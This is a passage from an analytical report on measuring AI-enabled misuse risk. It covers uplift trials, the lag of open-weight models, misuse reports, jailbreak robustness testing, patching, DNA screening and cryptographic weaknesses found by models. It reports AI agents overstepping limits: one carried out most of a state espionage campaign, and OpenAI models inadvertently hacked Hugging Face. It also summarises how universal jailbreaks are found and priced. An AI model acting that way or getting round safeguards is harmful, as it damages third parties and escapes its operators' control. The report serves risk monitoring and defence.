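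The revision result also has a weakness. Everyone who returned on the second day had the model, so part of any improvement could have come from four more hours of work. A group that revised its plans without AI would have shown how much. The comparison of new plans does not have this weakness, and the researchers required uplift in both comparisons, so the radiological finding is fairly solid. The developers then added training data and filters to reduce radiological uplift, and on a retest the model no longer exceeded the limits.

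The strict standard reduces false alarms but misses modest effects, so a finding of "no material uplift" in the other domains does not rule out some uplift. In the chemical domain, for instance, the model improved the practical side of existing plans, though not their science.

### Small samples

In the best-known earlier trial, a RAND exercise, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with internet search only and some with an AI model as well. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports that experts' ratings of how workable the plans were did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64% of the time.

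With only 15 teams, one unusually able team could shift its group's average, so the trial could have detected a very large effect but not a moderate one. The trial also used models from the summer of 2023. Its result was useful evidence against the claim that chatbots of that time had transformed attack planning, but it provides little evidence about models three years newer. It also does not contradict the radiological finding, because RAND studied only biological attacks. The much larger Amazon trial did not find material uplift for biological attacks either.

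Results from other small trials differ. According to the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, OpenAI tested 100 people in 2024 and found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant after correction. In 2025, Anthropic reported that participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with Claude Sonnet 4, but each group had only eight to ten people.

Reflection AI's comparison of Beam and Kimi K3 shows how much one participant can change an average. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten with each model, had five hours to write a laboratory plan for producing a dangerous virus. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would be about 1.1.

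Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. This is right for the typical participant, even without an internet-only group for comparison, because someone who scores zero with AI cannot have gained from it. But a security body also has to consider exceptional participants, since one capable attacker may be enough. In a trial this small, if one person in ten does well, the true share of novices who would do well could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

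### Laboratory trials

Writing a plan doesn't test whether someone can carry it out, so some researchers have moved the trials into real laboratories, where participants attempt safe procedures that require similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had done such work before, to attempt a common three-day procedure with bacteria. All ten had internet access, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

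Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in AI's favour about 26% of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to tell how much the model contributed.

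Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should stop aiming for statistical significance and record in detail where people get stuck and how they use the model. They had noticed, for example, that volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT kept getting instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Such observations help explain how uplift works, but a regulator can't use them to measure whether uplift has doubled since last year, so a monitoring body still needs some larger trials.

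*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 novices, who had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through laboratory tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. All had internet access, and about half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

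The null result was not strong evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Measures of partial progress were more informative. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate was about 1.4 times the comparison group's, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest that mid-2025 models gave novices modest help with laboratory work and probably did not triple their success rate. The researchers did the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

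The two laboratory trials show how hard it is to choose a suitable task. At Los Alamos, most of the people without AI eventually succeeded, which left little room for AI to help. In the larger trial, almost everyone failed, so any difference AI made would have been hard to detect. Ideally, few people could do the task without AI and many could do it with AI, but researchers don't know in advance which tasks meet that description. Both teams partly addressed this problem by recording each step separately.

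### Why AI helps more on a screen than at a bench

Trials on computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems that ranged from multiple-choice questions to design work, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered, novices with AI outscored experts without it.

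The models were largely the same ones that Hong and colleagues used, so newer models do not explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that text helps with knowledge and reasoning but is a poor way to teach manual skills. Participants in the laboratory trial, with or without AI, named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. In one task, the models often gave incorrect details. The AI group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

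Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Uplift could therefore rise without a new model, because people learn to ask better questions or a developer makes a tool easier to use. A monitoring body that repeats its trials only when a stronger model appears would miss this increase.

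Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for measuring how much AI helps. Between the second and eighth weeks of the laboratory trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

### The choice of participants

Most trials recruit novices because a test often used in safety frameworks is whether a model would enable attacks by people who could not otherwise carry them out. Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no relevant education, who could not act on the model's advice, and people with a completed degree in the subject, who might not need that advice. Most of their participants had taken at least one relevant university course.

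That is a sensible answer to the frameworks' question, but a body that monitors risk asks a wider one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that uplift may depend on what users already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. For instance, a trained chemist with no experience of biology already has laboratory skills and may lack only information. Trials of novices cannot show how much such a person would gain from AI.

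The evidence from hacking is mixed. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at RAND for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 people of different skill levels. On the easiest of three simulated attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder attacks with or without AI.

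Data from a hacking competition suggest the reverse. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained considerably, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. The comparison was not randomised, so the teams with AI may have differed from the others in other ways. The tools also differed from those in the RAND trial, where participants used chatbots rather than agents. A body concerned with both amateurs and professionals should test the two groups separately and not average their results.

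### Results that are out of date when they appear

An uplift trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, and models improve in the meantime. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a 2025 meeting at which one participant pointed out that research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and used models created in 2022.

The RAND hacking trial had the same problem on a shorter timescale. Its participants worked with models available around August 2025, and the results came out on 28 May 2026. If time horizons for hacking doubled every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, they grew almost fourfold between those dates.

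Four weeks later, RAND published results that superseded these findings. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that works on a computer by itself, running on models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when a process froze. Human participants had been given eight hours and nearly always failed the harder challenges.

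The retest had no human participants or comparison group, so it was not an uplift trial. But it showed that the trial's conclusion no longer applied, because the user only had to install a program and give it a goal. When an agent can do the whole task, the uplift for a novice is close to the agent's success rate, so a test of the agent alone is a good indicator of uplift. This is true of hacking practice targets but not yet of laboratory work, where someone still has to handle the materials.

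A monitoring body would do better to combine the methods of the two studies than to use either alone. It can set a baseline with a large human trial, then rerun the same tasks with each new agent for a few dollars. It needs another human trial only when the reruns suggest that the original result no longer holds.

### How quickly capabilities spread

A developer can limit who uses a closed model, watch for misuse and ban accounts. None of this works for an open-weight model, because users can run it privately and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. How long restricted access can help therefore depends on how soon an open-weight model becomes as capable as the closed one.

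The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this delay for hacking. It gives open and closed models the same tests and finds the earliest closed model that did as well as the best open one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* details the gap of four to seven months. On tests of separate skills, GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step simulated network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The longer gap rests on fewer tests, but it may mean that open models are further behind at sustaining a long attack than at the individual steps.

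Other estimates of the delay are similar. Lyptus Research ran 291 hacking tasks and put it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For AI in general, the AI Security Institute's trends report cites a range of four to eight months from external data.

Suppose hospitals need a year to replace computer systems that a new closed model can break into. If an open model catches up after four to seven months, the hospitals will be exposed for five to eight months, however well the developer guards its own model. Restricting access can still be worthwhile, because the developer can let defenders use the model first to find and repair flaws. But an organization can rely on the restriction only until an open model catches up, and any measure that takes longer than that to put in place has to start before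 the closed model comes out.

Open models may be as far behind closed models in ability as before, even though the delay has narrowed from the six to ten months of 2025. When time horizons doubled every eight months, a delay of six to ten months meant that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a delay of four to seven months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. Planning depends on the number of months, and defenders have fewer of them because the whole field is moving faster.

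The gap could also widen again. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably somewhat underestimated them. A body should plan using the short end of the range and measure the gap again after each major release.

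Access also depends on price. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of these models, but that may not deter an attacker who can run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. It refused some tasks, but this hardly hindered the testers, who asked again.

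AISI's estimate covers only hacking. In biology, knowledge that once required an expert is already widely available. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, and all scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for expert biologists answering questions in their own specialities. On a separate test, ten of the 13 models refused no more than 36% of the high-risk biological requests they should have refused. Restricting a new closed model cannot remove access to this knowledge, although it may still keep something more useful from attackers.

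### Intent

Few people want to carry out a mass attack, and the most direct evidence of their intent is the record of past plots. Gupta and colleagues use a database that contains 387 chemical, 89 biological and 42 radiological plots by people who apparently intended to release something harmful. They released it in 240 of these 518 cases, and 11 of the attacks, all chemical, caused 100 or more casualties. The database leaves out vague ideas that never became plots.

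These numbers suggest that lack of ability has prevented many deaths, since nearly half of the plotters got as far as an attack but very few caused large-scale casualties. They also show why intent is hard to use as a warning: plots are so rare that several years without one could be chance, and the record cannot include people who gave up because an attack seemed too difficult.

AI could bring those people back, in which case uplift would raise the number of attempts as well as the chance that each succeeds. The RAND hacking trial provides weak evidence for this. Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. The volunteers were not criminals, but attackers who would once have given up in the first hour may now carry on.

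For common crimes such as fraud and hacking, the number of attempts also reflects intent. Other signs are arrests, advertisements for criminal AI services and harmful requests to AI models. A request shows interest more than a plan, because curious people, researchers and novelists ask about the same things. It is stronger evidence of intent when the person names a target, tries to obtain materials or keeps trying to get round a refusal.

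### Misuse reports as data

AI companies see some attackers at work, so their reports come closest to direct observation of AI-enabled threats. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US organisation MITRE maintains. A shared catalogue lets a monitoring body compare reports from different companies and check them against what investigators find after break-ins.

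Most of the users wanted help with preparation. About 69% had the model develop attack tools, mainly malware, while only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered. This second group had the highest average risk scores. Its share of users is therefore a better indicator for a monitoring body than the total number of banned accounts, because it reflects the proportion of attackers who have moved from preparing with AI to attacking with it.

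Anthropic's risk score combines the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of users with a score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic also chose these accounts from a larger set of banned ones because it had enough detail about them, and the amount of detail may have changed during the year. The increase warrants a closer look, but it does not establish that attackers in general became more dangerous.

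The score adds its components, unlike the formula for risk, which multiplies them. Anthropic chose addition so that a user who has built a dangerous tool still stands out when no victim is known. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means that a monitoring body cannot read the score as a probability or use it to calculate expected harm.

### The GTG-1002 case

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code for espionage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the group as Chinese state-sponsored and says its targets included government agencies and technology companies. According to Anthropic's investigation, the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, including finding weaknesses, moving through networks and extracting data.

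The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but its technique count would not have singled it out. It used 30 techniques, while the typical user in Anthropic's data used 16, and several low-risk users had more than 30. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that linked the stages of an attack, so the AI could go from one to the next without waiting for a person. ATT&CK has no entry for this, so a body that counts techniques from the catalogue would miss the change that mattered most. It should ask companies to report how much of an operation ran without human direction.

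The case proves that a capable group was willing and able to use an AI agent against real targets, which no test on a simulated network could show. The figure of 80–90% is the share of the work that the AI did. It does not measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group might have done the same work with its own staff. The gain may have been in speed, cost or the number of targets. To estimate it, an analyst would need to know how many organisations the group could attack before it had the agent.

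Jackson and colleagues also describe an earlier case that is better evidence of uplift. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month, with demands of up to $500,000. That person probably couldn't have done so much so quickly alone without AI, but might have been able to hire help or buy ready-made tools instead.

### What misuse reports miss

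A company can report only misuse that takes place on its own models and that it detects. The number of cases it finds is roughly:

Cases found = attackers using AI × share using this company's models × share detected

The number can fall while the threat grows, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers using AI | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share using this company's models | 40% | 20% |
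| Share of those that the company detects | 50% | 50% |
| Cases found | 200 | 150 |

A company could find a quarter fewer cases of misuse even as the number of attackers rises by half, because many attackers have switched to other models. They are quite likely to switch as open-weight models improve, since nobody monitors what people do with a model on their own machines. The most careful attackers may switch first, in which case the company's sample would increasingly consist of amateurs.

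The share of cases a company detects can also change from year to year. If the company in the example had doubled that share in the second year, it would have found 300 cases, and the rise would have looked like a wave of new attacks. A company can distinguish better detection from an increase in attacks by running its current detection system on stored records from both years. A monitoring body can ask for that comparison, the total number of accounts the company banned, and an explanation of how it selected the cases it describes. Companies may leave out these details when they report voluntarily and have no legal requirements for what to include.

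Even a complete list of attacks involving AI would not show how many would have happened without it, because real cases have no comparison group. Someone who used AI to write malicious software might otherwise have bought the software or copied it from a forum. Trials can measure the difference AI makes because they have a comparison group, but their participants are volunteers with a few hours or weeks and no wish to hurt anyone, so trials lack the motives and targets of real attacks.

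Investigators can better estimate how much AI adds by comparing similar attackers before and after they start using it. They can look at how many targets the attackers reach, how long each break-in takes and whether they attempt things they never tried before. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies and threat analysts build a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would make such comparisons easier. The comparisons would still be less reliable than a trial, because attackers who take up AI early may have been improving anyway.

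## How well defences hold

An attacker helped by AI still has to defeat a defence, and vulnerability always depends on the attacker. The same lock protects less once burglars have a locksmith's skill.

Software updates show the effect in numbers. When a software maker releases a fix for a flaw, attackers can study it to learn what it repairs. They then try to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, before users have installed the fix. If the attackers finish first, the period of exposure is:

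Days exposed = days to install the fix − days to write the exploit

Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a fix and attackers take 25 days to write an exploit. Its systems are exposed for five days. If AI cuts exploit writing to two days, they are exposed for 28 days, even though the organisation works as fast as before. To get back to five days, it would have to install fixes within seven days.

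A body that recorded only patch installation times would see no change, so it also has to track how quickly attackers write exploits. But that second indicator eventually stops being informative. Once an exploit takes two days to write, even instant exploits would add only two days of exposure, so any large change in exposure has to come from defenders.

The Federation of American Scientists counts weaknesses in both technology and institutions as vulnerabilities. A monitoring body therefore has to look at the safeguards on AI models, technical defences elsewhere in society, and the organisations that must notice an attack and respond.

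### Safeguards on AI models

AI developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests. By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail test would therefore not have shown whether safeguards were improving, so the institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

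For requests about biological misuse, the time an expert needed to jailbreak a leading system rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two systems released six months apart. Part of this roughly 40-fold difference arose because the expert could find and apply a jailbreak that was already public for the earlier system, but needed a new one for the later system. Only the first attacker needs seven hours. If that person publishes the method, others can copy it in minutes until the developer blocks it, so a monitoring body should also record how quickly developers block the jailbreaks that testers report.

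Progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports results from the institute's team of simulated attackers, which Davies leads. The team took about five hours to defeat biological safeguards and ten minutes to defeat safeguards against other harmful content. It found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In 2026 the team got past the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This suggests that protection against hacking requests has improved, but it is one result for one model.

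A monitoring body cannot infer a model's robustness to attack from its general ability. The AI Security Institute found that differences in ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

Expert hours are a less suitable measure of robustness when software does the searching for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The research organisation FAR.AI measures robustness in dollars instead. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes its July 2026 tests of four leading models, which covered hacking and chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological, and explosive weapons. The testers combined mostly public techniques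 into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts. An attack counted as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of these fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Only a minimum can be estimated |
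| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Only a minimum can be estimated |

Expert guidance raised the share of universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 from 6% to 77%. But the experts succeeded most in the same fields as the random search, so a monitoring body can run an inexpensive automated search on every new model to find its weak areas and reserve its experts for measuring how weak those areas are.

One score per model is not enough, because defences can improve in one field and not in others. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker.

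Attackers can also try more than once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance that a model would withstand n of them would be:

P(withstands n attempts) = rⁿ

Here r is the share of attempts that the model refuses. If r is 91.5%, the model would refuse all of five attempts 64% of the time, but all of 20 attempts only 17% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but real attackers learn from each one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore includes a direct measurement of how the model handles repeated attempts, in which simulated attackers adjust their approach during a conversation. The model passes at a given number of attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

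These tests cover the model alone, without the monitoring programs that make jailbreaks harder in practice. A company can also ban a user who keeps trying, so the number of attempts a user gets before a ban is useful to know alongside the refusal rate. The strength of the safeguards matters more for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, because OpenAI classed it on release as its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking.

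Safeguards that eventually fail can still be worth having. The AI Security Institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders learn of a capability and when attackers can use it. Strong safeguards on the most capable models lengthen that time, which gives defenders longer to strengthen other defences.

### Patching

Some of an organisation's computers get a fix within hours and others never get it, but the formula for days exposed treats the fix as installed everywhere at once. A monitoring body therefore needs to know what share of systems is still unpatched on each day.

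In a hypothetical sector, 95% of systems are still unpatched two days after a fix is released, 50% after ten days and 15% after 25 days. An exploit ready in two days would work against 95% of systems, and one that takes 25 days would work against 15%. The share of systems still unpatched when a working exploit appears therefore combines the speed of attackers and defenders in a single number.

Average patching times are misleading when a few organisations are much slower than the rest. If 90 hospitals install a fix in five days and another ten take 200 days, the median is five days and the mean is about 25. Neither figure shows that ten hospitals are open to attack for more than half a year, during which criminals can find them by scanning the internet for unpatched systems.

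A zero-day leaves defenders further behind, because systems remain exposed until someone reports the flaw, the product's maker writes a fix and users install it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and produced a working exploit within 12 hours. An attacker would still need access to the computer before using the exploit to gain more control. Even so, 12 hours leaves little room for exploit writing to get faster, so a monitoring body would now learn more from tracking how quickly makers write fixes and users install them.

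Some equipment, such as old industrial controllers, cannot be updated, so time to patch does not apply. A monitoring body can instead count how many of these devices remain connected to a network.

### Screening of DNA orders

One of the defences against biological attack is the screening that some companies do when they make DNA to order. Before filling an order, these companies compare the requested sequence with a list of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check who the customer is. A monitoring body can measure how well this works by arranging test orders and recording the share that companies stop.

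As with tests of models, a small sample can hide failures. Companies that stop all 60 test orders could still be missing about 5% of such orders, at 95% confidence. The average across companies can also be falsely reassuring. If 19 companies each stop 98% of dangerous orders and one does not screen, the average is 93%, but a buyer who finds the company that does not screen faces no obstacle.

Imperfect screening leaves a similar gap even when every company takes part. If five companies each stop 90% of dangerous orders and work independently, a buyer who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting one through. The chance would be much smaller if the first company to refuse an order warned the others, so a body should test both whether companies refuse dangerous orders and what happens after a refusal.

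AI can weaken screening even if companies screen orders exactly as before. Screening checks whether an order resembles something on the list, and AI tools that design proteins may produce harmful ones that resemble nothing on it. Unless the test orders keep up with what these tools can do, the share caught will stay high while real protection falls.

Developers can also address the problem in the design tools themselves by not training them on dangerous data. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that this worked for open-weight protein models and had little other effect. However, users might be able to undo the safeguard by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. A body that relies on this safeguard should find out how much fine-tuning that would take.

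### Institutions

An attack that gets past the technical defences may still do little harm if someone notices it in time. The time available depends on the attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest takeover of the UK institute's Zero Energy network took just over five hours. If a company's security staff leave at 6 pm and return at 9 am, nobody is watching for 15 hours. That gap was less dangerous when an intrusion took several days, so staffing that was once adequate can become a vulnerability. Useful indicators include the hours of the week when someone is on duty, the share of vacant security posts, and the time from an alarm to the first action.

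Detection time, the period between an intrusion and its discovery, is an imperfect measure of defence because the published average covers only the intrusions that somebody found. The average can also rise when defences improve. If better tools reveal an intruder who has been in a network for two years, that case will raise the average even though the organisation is now safer.

Even the companies that build AI models can respond too slowly. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

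Exercises avoid the problem with detection times, because the organisers know exactly when the simulated attack began. They also show whether a defence works under pressure. In June 2026, officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance told company boards that having controls was not enough and leaders must be confident the controls would work in a real incident. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes their statement.

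The most alarming exercise result of 2026 is poorly documented. US Senator Mark Warner said the general in charge of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* notes that the NSA itself has issued no statement. Warner did not say how many systems the model broke into or whether anyone was trying to stop it. An exercise is useful as an indicator only if organisers record how far the attackers got, when staff noticed them and whether staff removed them, and then repeat the exercise under similar conditions.

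### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Computers protect messages and verify identities using mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For decades, much of this security has come from RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Planners expected quantum computers to break both one day, so standards bodies prepared replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. Most organisations treated the existing methods as fixed until then.

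In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the cryptography is no weaker than before, but finding a way through it now takes less effort.

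The companies did not name the affected methods. Matthew Prince, who heads the network company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects his and other reactions.

Replacing cryptography takes years, so the move to post-quantum cryptography has to start long before an attack is practical. On 2 December the NSA described a significant threat and urged the operators of national security systems to move faster. On the same day, it and two other US offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat", as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Given the long lead time, both statements can be true. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Google is aiming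 for 2029, while Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

Attackers can also store encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method, which the NSA warns is already happening. The time for which a secret may be exposed is then:

Years exposed = years to replace the cryptography + years the data must stay secret − years until an attack is practical

Suppose an organisation needs four years to replace its encryption, its records must stay secret for ten years, and an attack becomes practical in eight. The last records it sends under the old encryption must stay secret until year 14, but attackers can read them from year eight, so they are exposed for six years. A shop on the same timeline whose messages lose their value within a week would have no such exposure. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, similarly advises organisations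 with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster and most others to take a measured approach.

A monitoring body can track the first two terms but can only guess at the third. It can ask whether organisations know where they use cryptography, what share of their systems has moved to the new standards, and how long it would take to change methods again. The NSA emphasised in its advice that being able to replace a cryptographic method matters as much as the method's strength.

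The replacements need watching too. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards. The attack is unrelated to the weaknesses described in the joint statement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged it impractical. But Anthropic was "somewhat less confident" about the mathematics behind the two standards in the long run.

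An earlier sign came in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature method, and a better attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. A monitoring body that waited for a practical break would have recorded nothing in July or November. Counting theoretical advances and asking cryptographers how much effort each one saved an attacker would have given it several months' warning that AI was becoming good at this work.

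### Why vulnerability is harder to track than capability

A test can prove that a model is able to break into a test network or that a defence fails, but it can't prove that a defence will hold, because it covers only the attacks that the testers tried. FAR.AI's attack techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and the researchers tried 1,500 combinations on each model. If one combination in 10,000 worked against Claude Fable 5, there would be more than 10,000 working combinations, yet 1,000 random attempts would miss them all about 90% of the time.

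Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, so they treat their test as a minimum standard. A model that fails it lacks protections that other companies already use, but a model that passes may still be insecure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in resisting the worst attacks as slow, even though developers have added more layers of protection.

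Because an attacker refused by one AI model can try another, the average robustness of models has little bearing on what attackers can obtain. Even very weak safeguards do not matter on a model with no dangerous knowledge, so a monitoring body should look at the least protected model among those capable enough to help. That model can change with every release.

Attackers also adapt to the defence, unlike the tasks in a capability test. Developers train new models to resist known jailbreaks, so results on a fixed set of attacks improve even if new attacks work as well as before. OpenAI's fixed set contains prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat its earlier models, which gives GPT-6 Astra an advantage in the comparison. To check whether the improvement extends to other attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. A monitoring body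 needs new attacks for each round of tests, alongside some old ones for comparison.

Publishing the results can help attackers. OpenAI keeps part of its assessment of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards private for this reason, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the methods behind their cryptographic findings. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Caputo and colleagues report that during the week of the cryptography warnings, cryptocurrency prices plunged and even security experts struggled to judge the danger. A body can publish hours, costs and percentages and give the details only to those who can repair the weakness, but outsiders then cannot check the figures.

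Finally, nobody holds the data for a whole sector. A hospital may know how many of its own computers are unpatched, but it doesn't know the number in other hospitals and has reasons not to publish its own figure. Some organisations lack data even on their own systems. The NSA advises them to begin with an inventory of the cryptography they use, which suggests that they don't already have one. By contrast, a single laboratory can measure a model's hacking skill in a few weeks.

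### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

AI helps both attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and the dispute is about which side gains more. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they were particularly concerned about hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. The companies also wrote that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Several of them sell the tools they recommend, but independent tests support both claims.

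The skills needed to attack and defend software overlap almost completely. After GPT-6 Astra found flaws in real products, OpenAI had it write reports and fixes, and passed the findings to the software's maintainers. With Daybreak Blue, a form of access for defenders, the model completed every task in OpenAI's tests of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities.

Defenders can search their own code before they release it, and one fix can protect every user. But an attacker needs only one flaw and does not have to worry about breaking anything, whereas a hospital has to check that an update will not stop its equipment from working. AI can write a fix in minutes, but it does not make that check much faster. AI therefore probably helps defenders more where updates install automatically, as in web browsers, and attackers more where installation is slow or impossible.

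How well defences hold also depends heavily on whether AI removes software flaws faster than programmers and new AI software add them. If it does, software will become harder to attack, and the present danger will be temporary.

Cryptographers have a similar argument for optimism. Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is already replacing its standards. Methods that survive will deserve more confidence. His argument fails if AI undermines every hard problem on which cryptography could be based. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise argues that testing cryptography under stress makes it stronger. This is convincing for methods that organisations can still replace in time, but stronger cryptography will not protect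 messages that an adversary has already stored.

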